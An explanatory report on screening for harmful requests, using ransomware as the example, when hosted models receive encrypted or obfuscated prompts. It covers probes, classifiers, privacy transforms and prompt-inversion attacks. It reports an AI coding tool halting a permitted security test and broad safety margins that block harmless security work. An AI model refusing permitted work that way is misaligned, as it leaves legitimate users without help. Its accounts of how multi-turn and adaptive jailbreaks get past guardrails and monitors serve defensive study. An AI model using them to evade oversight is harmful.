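# Detecting Harmful Requests When the Cloud Sees Only Encoded Prompts

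## What the cloud receives and what a safety check needs

A hosted language model runs on computers that the user doesn't own. Software on the user's side (the client) sends a prompt over the internet, and the company that runs the model (the host) computes a reply and sends it back. Ordinarily the host receives the prompt as readable text, which lets it screen for requests it does not want to serve but also creates a privacy problem, since the text may contain medical notes or unreleased code. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to the limits that JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs placed on their staff's use of ChatGPT in 2023.

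Researchers and companies have built systems in which the host does the computing without receiving readable text, but most safety screening relies on reading that text.

Two requests will serve as an example throughout. One asks for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. The other asks for a tool that detects ransomware on a company's network. A host would want to refuse the first and serve the second. The requests share a subject and many of the same words, so a check that picks up only the topic will get one of them wrong.

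### From text to reply

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a row of numbers in an embedding table that has one row per vocabulary entry. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the table has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each, according to *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (Roopa and Roopa, 2026). A 50-token request for a ransomware detector therefore becomes a grid of 50 by 5,120 numbers, which the rest of the model processes.

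The grid passes through this model's 64 layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token, using that token and the ones before it. The model uses the final layer's hidden state for the last token to score every entry in the vocabulary and pick the next token. It adds that token to the sequence and runs again until the reply is complete.

The client could hide information at each stage, and the host could run a check there. The client can reword or blank out details in the text, and the host can run a classifier on the words. The client can also swap token numbers according to a secret list. If the client looks up the embeddings itself and shifts them before sending them, the host could try to train a classifier on the shifted vectors. Inside the model, the host can attach a probe, a small classifier that runs on hidden states, unless the client has arranged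 for those states to stay encrypted. The host can also read the reply as the model produces it, unless only the client can decode it.

Any such check that is separate from the model's own training is a guardrail, and the next section covers the main types. All of them need input in the form they were designed for. A host that holds only shifted vectors can't use a text classifier, even one that can tell the two ransomware requests apart in English.

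### Why raw embeddings and hidden states are not private

Sending embeddings in place of text is already a standard feature. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, accepts them if the operator turns the option on. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* advises turning it on only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape can crash the engine. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents the feature as a "secure alternative to traditional text prompts", but its complete worked example looks up the embeddings for a short question in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and sends them unchanged.

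The embedding rows do not hide the prompt, since an open model's embedding table is public and anyone can match each row to its token, as Roopa and Roopa point out. Keeping the table secret would not help much, because the client needs it to do the lookup. Being able to recover the prompt has a limited benefit for safety. A host that accepts raw embeddings can screen them as well as it screens text, provided it converts them back first.

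Hidden states can still reveal the prompt, even though the model has mixed the tokens together many times by then. Let r(s) be the final hidden state that a prompt s produces. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of this type, two different prompts s and s′ give r(s) ≠ r(s′) with probability one over the random starting weights, and that ordinary training preserves this. The argument is roughly that each part of the model is a very smooth function of its weights, so for any two prompts, the weights that make their final hidden states coincide either include every possible setting or form a set of zero volume. Some setting always separates the two prompts, which rules out the first case. Deliberately rounding the numbers can still create coincidences, but the team found none in billions of comparisons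 on six models.

According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a prompt is recoverable in principle because there is one correct answer, but that answer is difficult to compute efficiently. Researchers have come close in practice. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Dong, Meng and colleagues rebuilt a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. Huang and colleagues recovered about 97.5% of tokens from the output of the first attention layer, where recovery is easiest, when nothing protected the vectors.

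Some of the more promising safety checks also use hidden states. Dong and colleagues note that auditors can use them to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but that an auditor with this access could also rebuild the prompts. Sharing unprotected hidden states, even if only for safety purposes, is therefore close to sharing the text.

### The curious host and the malicious client

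Papers on private inference usually assume an "honest-but-curious" host, which runs the agreed computation correctly but tries to learn the prompt from the data it handles. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, assume a host like this, and so do Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*. Huang and colleagues also treat the client as a possible attacker, but only one that tries to obtain the provider's model weights. None of the three papers considers a user who makes harmful requests, such as asking for ransomware.

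In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) include a malicious client in their threat model. This client follows the encryption protocol but may encrypt any prompt, including jailbreaks. If a guardrail blocks the request, the client may also search the returned data for traces of the suppressed reply. They observe that work on encrypted inference often leaves malicious clients out of scope. The omission matters because encryption that protects prompts from the server also makes harmful requests harder to detect.

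A formal privacy guarantee makes the conflict plain. Huang and colleagues want what the host sees to be computationally indistinguishable for any two prompts with the same public details, such as prompt length and reply length. This means that no feasible computation by the host should tell the two prompts apart noticeably better than guessing. If the guarantee holds and the two ransomware requests are padded to equal length and given replies of equal length, the host cannot tell which one it has served.

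A better classifier cannot fix this, because the definition rules out any classifier that uses only what the host can see. A designer can accept a weaker guarantee, compute the verdict somewhere the host cannot see, or deliberately reveal one small piece of information. A weaker guarantee leaves the host some information for detecting harmful requests, but it also helps a curious host learn about the prompts, though not necessarily to the same degree.

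### Four ways of hiding a prompt

With noisy or displaced vectors, the client looks up the embeddings itself and alters them before sending. It may add random noise or use the output of a small trained network. The host then runs its normal model on the altered vectors. The aim is to change them enough to prevent a table lookup but not so much that the model loses the meaning. The host still generates the reply in plain text and can read it, so it would see any private details the reply repeats, as well as any working ransomware the model produces.

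A keyed transform relies on a secret that the client keeps. In Lin and colleagues' system, the client creates a secret reshuffling of the vocabulary, so that token 500 might be sent as token 91,204. Before sending any prompts, the client rearranges the model's embedding table and output layer to match, disguises the remaining weights with noise and matrix operations, and gives the altered model to the host. The host runs it much like any other model, but receives and returns scrambled tokens, and the client translates the reply back.

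Homomorphic encryption lets the host compute on ciphertext and return an encrypted result that only the client can open. The prompt and every hidden state derived from it stay encrypted. This computation is slow. Fan and colleagues' design took 366.4 seconds to run a 128-token input through all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 processor, and it was about four and a half times faster than the earlier design they compared it with.

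With sealed hardware, by contrast, the model receives the plain prompt, but inside a part of the machine that the operator is not supposed to be able to see into. Under Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts the request so that only servers it has already verified can open it. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data, and it has no general-purpose logging that could keep a copy. The security company Irregular, introducing a white paper it wrote with Anthropic, explains that the model inside such hardware works on unencrypted data. An ordinary text classifier could therefore run there too.

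The table shows what reaches the host in readable form during normal operation. It does not cover what a determined host might reconstruct.

| How the prompt travels | Prompt | Hidden states | Reply | Length and timing | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raw embeddings | Yes, after a table lookup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy or displaced vectors | Altered vectors only | Yes, but computed from altered vectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
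| Keyed transform | Scrambled | Scrambled | Scrambled | Yes | Yes |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | No | No | Prompt length and running time | Yes |
| Sealed hardware | No | No | No | Yes, in some form | Depends on the operator |

The "yes" entries under "Account" assume an ordinary login, which none of these encodings conceals. Operators of sealed hardware differ in whether they can link a request to an account. Tinfoil sells access to models in such hardware, and its *Security and Privacy FAQ* lists what its staff can see for each request: the sender's network address, the timing and size of the traffic, the number of tokens in and out, and the customer's account details. Apple sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the network address, and uses single-use credentials that prove a request is legitimate without tying it to a person. Apple's approach gives stronger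 privacy but leaves the operator with no obvious account to suspend if something looks wrong.

### Refusing, detecting, blocking and investigating

Whether safety "still works" on hidden prompts is really four questions, one of which is whether the model refuses harmful requests. Refusal is produced by the model's own computation, so nobody has to see the prompt. If the hidden version of the computation behaves like the normal one, the model can still refuse a request for ransomware, though under homomorphic encryption the host would never learn that anyone had made one.

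Detecting misuse requires the host to learn something. In Tinfoil's chat product, automated safeguards review the model's replies inside the sealed hardware. If they find a violation, the host can receive a flag and a conversation number, attached to the user's account, but the conversation and even the category of violation stay inside. Tinfoil does not moderate traffic through its API, which uses the same hardware, so the host learns nothing about misuse there.

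Min and colleagues show that a server can block a harmful request without learning that it has done so. Their server computes the guardrail's verdict in encrypted form and uses the encrypted verdict to choose between the model's reply and a stock refusal. The client then decrypts whichever one the verdict selected. Because the server never learns the verdict, it cannot count how many ransomware requests it blocks or notice that one customer keeps trying.

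When the automatic checks are wrong or unsure, an operator with access to plain text can investigate by rereading the conversation or passing it to a human moderator. Min and colleagues point out that encrypted inference removes this fallback, and that the loss is worst for attacks spread over several messages, in which each message may look harmless on its own. Tinfoil may hold encrypted backups of chats, but the keys are on the user's device. If its safeguards mistakenly flagged the person building a ransomware detector, the company would see the same flag as for the person building ransomware, and it could not open the conversation to tell them apart.

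## How plain-text prompts are screened

A host that can read its traffic usually runs several checks, because one may catch a harmful request that another misses. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Any system that hides the prompt should be compared with this kind of layered screening, including the mistakes it makes.

### Three error rates

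*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares thirteen guardrail set-ups using three error rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful reply, so it measures the model and the guardrail together. The pass rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the guardrail lets through, whatever the model then does. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail blocks.

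The attack success rate and the pass rate can differ widely. In one test with 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, Llama Guard, a language model tuned to classify unsafe content, let 95.2% through, but only 4.4% led to a harmful reply. The share was also 4.4% with no guardrail, so the low rate was due to the model behind the guardrail, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rather than to Llama Guard.

An encoding could separate the two rates in the same way. If it garbles a request for ransomware, the guardrail may pass the request while the model fails to interpret it. The attack success rate would then fall only because the model had become less useful.

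The false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts a tester picks. No guardrail in the comparison blocked more than 8.3% of a set of ordinary instructions, but the worst guardrail blocked 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. A request for a ransomware detector is more like the prompts in the second set.

### The model's own refusal

Refusal requires nothing extra, since it is part of how the model answers, but it is unreliable on its own. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no guardrail gave harmful replies to 23.7% of attack prompts on average. The figure ranged from 2% for one attack method to 91% for a method that adapts over several turns.

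That is a small model from 2024, but a large recent one shows the same weakness. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe attacks on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. An automated attacker succeeded in only 8.27% of its attempts, but because it could try many times, it got at least one harmful result for 77 of 88 harmful goals.

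### A classifier on the prompt

A prompt classifier reads the user's text and can stop a request before the model processes it. Meta's Prompt Guard is small, with 86 million parameters, and adds almost no delay or memory use, but Wang and colleagues found that it let through 59.7% of attack prompts on average. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, let through 28.0% when it checked prompts. Its attack success rate of 13.5% was the lowest in the comparison, but it was also among the slowest and used the most memory.

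Companies that run frontier models train their own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first published design, which uses one classifier on the prompt and another on the reply. Anthropic generated artificial training examples from a "constitution", a written description of what is and isn't allowed. When the rules change, staff can edit the document and generate new examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents the system's successor, reports that the original increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

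### Probes on hidden states

A probe reuses the hidden states the model has already computed for a prompt. The simplest kind is linear. For a hidden state h, it computes z = w · h + b, where w is a list of weights as long as h and b is a single number, and then converts z to a score between 0 and 1. Developers fit w and b to labelled examples so that harmful text scores high.

Linear probes need very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they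 guarded.

Later designs perform as well as much larger classifiers. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) take the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each layer and measure its distance from the average harmful prompt and from the average safe one, adjusting for how widely prompts spread in each direction. They then classify the prompt using a weighted sum over the most informative layers.

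The method's best version averaged an F1 score of 90.18 out of 100 on eight public test sets, against 88.93 for WildGuard, the strongest dedicated guard model tested. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The method added less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process the prompt and flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. But F1 depends on the proportion of prompts that are harmful, which is far higher in public test sets than in real traffic.

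Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that simple designs failed on long prompts (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts, because a short harmful request barely changes the average. The probe the researchers chose for further work missed 3.03%. It takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

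The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. False alarms are harmless prompts that were flagged, and misses are attacks that were let through.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.71% | 14.09% |
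| Harmless security conversations over several turns | False alarms | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Misses | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that another model has disguised | Misses | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Both classifiers raise far more false alarms on security questions than on ordinary coding. The team accepted this when it set the probe's threshold. It weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and twenty-five times as heavily as a false alarm on a security question, because attacks are rare and most users never ask about security.

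The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so a cascade runs the probe first. It allows requests that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower weighted error than either classifier had alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. Google has used these findings in probes that now run on the public versions of Gemini.

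Alfano and colleagues built a probe for longer sessions in which a model writes code and runs commands. It updates a running summary at each token, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. They set it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. It then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test data, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%.

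The comparison favours the probe in some ways. The team trained the probe on about a million labelled passages of this kind, whereas Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that they prompted with the cyber policy. Another language model labelled the passages, and the team left out any it did not label consistently, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. On isolated requests from a different test set, Kimi K3 caught nearly as many harmful requests as the probe (75.5% against 78.7%) and raised about half as many false alarms.

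Running the probe on its own graphics processor slowed Beam's text generation by 0.6%. When the probe and the model shared a processor and served 64 users at once, the slowdown was 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### A classifier on the reply

A reply classifier checks the model's output as it is generated and can stop it partway. It can catch a request that looked harmless until the model answered it, but it usually takes longer than a prompt check because it can't start until the reply does. Wang and colleagues tested GuardReasoner on both prompts and replies and found little difference in protection. The attack success rate was 13.5% when it checked prompts and 14.1% when it checked replies.

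Separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply can miss exchanges that look harmful only when the two are read together. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this weakness in Anthropic's first design. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then checks it again alongside each new part of the reply. This improved protection but used 50% more compute.

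To reduce compute, they screened exchanges with a lighter classifier first and sent only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word cannot trigger it, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This combination works better than two text classifiers, apparently because the probe tends to make different mistakes from a text classifier.

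Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version. In the table below, a "serious flaw" means an attack that drew detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
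| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell. The safety gain from the last step is less certain because it rests on testers finding only one flaw in about 1,700 hours, and one or two more would have erased the gain. All four systems screen for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biologists and chemists may ask for sensitive information, but most users never ask about these subjects, whereas programmers ask about security every day. A malware filter with the same design is therefore unlikely to reach a 0.05% refusal rate.

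When a classifier flags a prompt as a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply away from harm instead of blocking the prompt. If the flag is mistaken, this disrupts the user's work less than an outright refusal would.

### Patterns across an account

The host can detect some misuse only by looking at many requests from the same customer. To do this, it reviews stored conversations together with account details such as payment records or network location. This review happens after the reply is sent, so the host can use slower and stronger tools. Anthropic, for example, runs real-time classifiers and also more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreak attempts that got through.

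People carry out the last stage of screening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that its threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes another case, in which the company cut off several users who had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to make a weapon. It based the decision on their conduct over time, which no single prompt would have shown.

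The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the loss of privacy. Investigators need to read conversations, so the host usually has to store them for a while, although some operators of sealed hardware try to monitor misuse without storing text.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, are correct.

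In general, if p is the share of malicious requests, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on f. In the example, raising detection from 90% to 100% increases that share only from 0.9% to 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

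Most alarms from real detectors would also be false if harmful requests were rare. At a stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and flagged 0.98% of harmless ones. If 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.8% of the probe's alarms would be correct. At the same setting, it flagged only 0.09% of a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions. With that lower rate, about 8% of its alarms would be correct, assuming it still caught as many harmful sessions. Given Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate, at most a fifth of refusals could be correct if 1 query in 10,000 were malicious, even if the system caught every malicious query.

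A host can't suspend 10,000 customers to stop 90, so it needs a second check. Suppose it sends the 10,089 flagged requests to another detector that has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes. The second detector would flag 81 of the malicious requests and about 100 of the harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A human reviewer could read all 181. In practice the detectors' mistakes overlap somewhat, so a probe and a text classifier make a better pair than two text classifiers, whose mistakes overlap more.

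Each step depends on access to the content. The second classifier in Anthropic's and Google's cascades is a language model that reads the text, and the reviewer also relies on the text for evidence. Even if a host could run a probe on encoded prompts that was as accurate as the best ones above, it would still have thousands of alarms and no ordinary way to sort them.

### Why malware is a hard category

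Anthropic divides security requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups. It prohibits developing ransomware and other malware. It treats defensive work as benign, including analyzing logs, configuring detection tools and reverse engineering malware. The two groups in between are dual-use, one high-risk and one low-risk. The two ransomware requests described at the start fall into opposite groups despite their similar wording.

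The wording of a defender's requests can get even closer to a criminal's as the work goes on. Someone building a ransomware detector needs to know how ransomware selects and encrypts files, and may then want a program that behaves the same way to test the detector. The request for that program could match a criminal's almost word for word.

Security professionals regularly need help of this kind. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group. Anley says it is almost impossible to confirm that a software flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The attempt shows how urgent a repair is, and repeating it afterwards shows whether the repair worked. But an attacker could use the same working example to break in.

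Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is harmful depends on context, meaning "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Prompts rarely include this information, and users can lie about it, so the company blocks such requests by default. It also blocks many low-risk and even harmless requests as a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attackers but causes more false alarms. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

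Screening can also block legitimate security work. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that restrictive models hold back security teams responding to an attack. In November 2026 a software engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for weaknesses in the engineer's own product. It found one, and then the safeguards stopped the work. As KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out, Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test systems they own. The policy also says that a block does not in itself mean that a user has broken the rules.

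Hosts have responded by checking who the user is. Anthropic offers verified security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks, and OpenAI has a similar programme. Verification helps supply missing context, but it reduces users' privacy. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer, techtipsy, complains that applicants must hand over identity documents and give up any exemption from data retention. These terms are awkward for people who work with undisclosed flaws and have good reason to keep their prompts private. The engineer finished the job with an open model instead. InternetUA reports complaints that even verified users may get a full answer to a request one day and a refusal of the same request on another.

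### Where plain-text screening fails

Screening is unreliable even with access to the text, especially when intent emerges over several turns. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that plans a conversation and adjusts it to the model's answers. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against nearly every guardrail. The three guardrails that could use the conversation's history did no better, with attack success rates of 95% to 96%. The most effective guardrail tested examines the model's internal responses to a prompt, but the attack still succeeded against it 64% of the time.

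These were research guardrails protecting small models, and the attack was tested on only 100 harmful goals. Newer systems do better but still miss some attacks. The Gemini probe missed about a quarter of attacks that built up over several turns, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks on Beam through their probe, the share of attempts that succeeded undetected fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, and even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

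In Anthropic's testing, no paid tester found a single method that worked on all the target questions against a system that ran two text classifiers in sequence. Experts outside the paid programme did find such methods, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Timing also matters, because the model might already have given some of the harmful help by the time an alarm comes. In Alfano and colleagues' test data, 2,828 sessions contained something harmful. At the looser setting, their probe raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful passage in 1,865 of these sessions and after it in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168.

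## Noisy and learned transforms of embeddings

Most systems in which the client alters a prompt's embeddings before sending them fit one formula:

Z = E + a·Δ + noise

Here E is the grid of original embeddings and Z is the grid that the host receives. A trained network computes the displacement Δ from the prompt, and the number a controls how much of it the client applies. The client can draw new random noise for each prompt. Some systems use only noise, while others rely mainly on Δ.

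The model must still respond to Z much as it would to E, so it may still understand a request for ransomware, and could then either refuse it or write the ransomware.

### Random noise

Designers usually draw the noise from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, or from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak. Laplace noise can guarantee that if the embeddings of two tokens are a distance D apart, no output is more than e^(εD) times as likely for one token as for the other, where ε is the privacy parameter. Lowering ε makes all tokens harder to tell apart, and the guarantee is strongest for tokens with similar embeddings because D is small.

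Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, generate this noise by picking a random direction and a random length for each vector. The average length is the number of dimensions divided by epsilon, or about 410 for 4,096 dimensions and an epsilon of 10. Large models have embeddings with many dimensions, so they need either a lot of noise or a high epsilon, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

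Simple noise degrades the model's answers before it hides the prompt. Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences*, added Gaussian noise of fixed strength to the embeddings of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. They then tried to recover the prompt with a nearest-neighbour lookup, which matches each altered vector to the closest row of the public embedding table. The model's average benchmark score had dropped by 20 percentage points before any lookups failed.

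Noise damages code even more, because one wrong token can stop a program from working. *NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for generating code privately and compares it with two earlier methods that add fresh noise to every prompt. The earlier methods produced text resembling code only when epsilon was above 5,000, and even then none of their programs passed the tests. *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs* (2026) likewise describes complex generation as "unattainable" for existing designs based on random noise. Noise this strong would prevent the model from writing working ransomware only because it would prevent it from writing any working software.

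NOIR gets better results by altering each token's embedding once and reusing the altered version in every prompt, which gives the model a consistent vocabulary. The client also runs the model's first layer and last four layers, and retrains them to suit the new vocabulary. With an epsilon of 13, a version built on CodeLlama-7B solved 41.7% of a set of basic Python problems on the first attempt, almost as many as without the protection.

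That epsilon is high, however. NOIR's guarantee doesn't depend on the distance between tokens, so with an epsilon of 13, one token can be up to e^13 (about 442,000) times as likely as another to produce a given vector. The reconstruction attacks the team tried mostly failed, which is stronger evidence for NOIR's privacy.

### Averaging tokens before adding noise

In Yoon and colleagues' system, PPFT (Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning), a small encoder model on the client turns the prompt into one vector per token. The client averages these vectors in groups of k, which removes some detail, then adds Laplace noise to each average and rescales the result. With k = 4, a 50-token request for a ransomware detector becomes 13 vectors. The host converts them to the size its model expects and generates a reply from them.

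An ordinary model could not interpret these vectors, so the team trains the system in two stages. It first trains the encoder and the host's model to work together without noise. It then trains the host's side on noisy vectors made from medical and legal questions.

The retraining helps considerably. On three medical and legal test sets, PPFT with Llama-3.1-8B averaged 73.1% accuracy. An older method, which adds noise to each word's embedding and then substitutes the nearest word, averaged 27.5%. But the noise still lowers PPFT's accuracy substantially, since PPFT averaged 92.9% without it.

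Larger groups give more privacy but less accuracy. On the legal test set, raising the group size k from 4 to 16 lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 76.3%. It also lowered the overlap between the original prompts and an attacker's reconstructions from 0.41 to 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that overlap comes from a long standard instruction that many of the legal prompts share.

The reconstructions tend to preserve the form of a prompt but lose its details. In one example, the prompt described a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis and asked for the likely diagnosis. The attacker's reconstruction described a 28-year-old woman with asthma and asked the same question. On one medical test set, the attacker recovered about 1% of details about patients' past conditions and 10% of their symptoms.

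A safety check would probably have trouble with reconstructions like these. The host might learn that someone wanted a program involving ransomware, but not whether the program was meant to detect it or to lock people's files. The host would then have to block both kinds of request or allow both.

### Training a network to choose the displacement

Random noise disturbs everything in an embedding, including whatever the model needs to answer well. A trained network can instead learn changes that have little effect on the model's output. The Stained Glass Transform, which Roberts and colleagues developed at Protopia AI, works this way. A small network takes the embeddings of the whole prompt and computes a displacement for each token and the amount of noise to add to each number in its embedding. The client applies both and sends the result to the host, whose model needs no changes.

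The network is trained with two goals. The first is for the host's model to predict the same next tokens from the altered vectors, Z, as from the originals, E. The second is to make the originals hard to reconstruct. To do this, training reduces the mutual information between Z and E, which measures how much Z reveals about E. It also turns each altered vector towards a right angle with its original and keeps its length close to that of a typical embedding.

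On Llama-3.3-70B, the transform lowered the average benchmark score by only 0.38 percentage points, and nearest-neighbour lookup failed for 98.2% of tokens. This is a much better tradeoff than random noise, but the failure of one kind of lookup doesn't prove that the prompt is private. In another of the team's experiments, a network trained with a simpler goal made nearest-neighbour lookup fail for 99.98% of tokens by moving most vectors directly away from their original positions. An attacker who knew this and guessed the farthest token instead was wrong only 3.2% of the time.

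An attacker who fails on most tokens can also still learn a lot from a prompt. The team tested a small model, trained with the full set of goals, on prompts containing personal information. Lookup failed for 86.8% of tokens, but the attacker still recovered about 47% of the personal information.

### What the Qwen3.8-27B transform costs

Roopa and Roopa trained a similar network, with 55.6 million parameters, for Qwen3.8-27B. It reads the whole prompt, so the same word can receive different displacements in different contexts. Their training objective has four parts:

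- The model should make the same predictions along a reference answer whether it receives E or Z.
- Each altered vector should point in a different direction from its original.
- Each vector should keep roughly its original length.
- The noise should be large, although this part has so little weight that its effect is negligible.

The approach closely follows *OSNIP* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), except that *OSNIP* also uses a secret key. Roopa and Roopa trained their transform on 800 general instructions, none longer than 96 tokens. They turned the noise off for testing and set a to 1, so the host received E + Δ.

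They measured the transform's effect on accuracy with 1,490 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%, a net loss of 23 correct answers. The transform turned 68 of the 1,226 correct answers into wrong ones and 45 wrong answers into correct ones. On average, 30.1% of the tokens in a prompt no longer matched their original under nearest-neighbour lookup.

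In most of the answers that the transform broke, the model had been close to choosing another option. The table groups the 1,226 questions by the gap between the model's scores for its top two options before the transform.

| Gap between top two options | Questions | Answers broken | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 73 | 29 | 39.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 85 | 17 | 20.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 161 | 11 | 6.8% |
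| 2 to 4 | 310 | 8 | 2.6% |
| 4 or more | 597 | 3 | 0.5% |

Questions with a gap under 1 made up 13% of the total but two-thirds of the correct answers that became wrong. The wrong answers that became correct also came from questions with a small gap.

Adjusting the transform did little to improve the trade-off between hiding tokens and preserving answers. Setting a to 0.8 hid only 1.1% of tokens but still broke 48 answers, and setting it to 0.5 hid none and broke 33. Training new versions with more emphasis on hiding raised the hidden share to 35–40% but roughly doubled the number of broken answers. The transform hid 41.5% of tokens in prompts of up to 96 tokens but only 13.0% in those of 385 or more, possibly because it had trained only on short prompts.

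### Why the prompt was recoverable

Roopa and Roopa then tested a stronger attacker, who has a transform trained by the same recipe and can run it on any text. On 96 short prompts, this attacker recovered all 2,794 content tokens. Nearest-neighbour lookup had failed for 59.7% of the tokens in the same prompts, so that test alone would have suggested that the transform hid more than half of the text.

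The attack works because the transform changes only part of each vector. The network compresses its information to 1,024 numbers before it computes the displacement, so the displacement can vary in at most 1,024 independent directions. An embedding has 5,120 dimensions, which leaves at least 4,096 directions in which E passes through unchanged. An attacker who knows which directions the transform uses can disregard them and identify the token from the rest. In the experiment, accounting for just 64 directions was enough.

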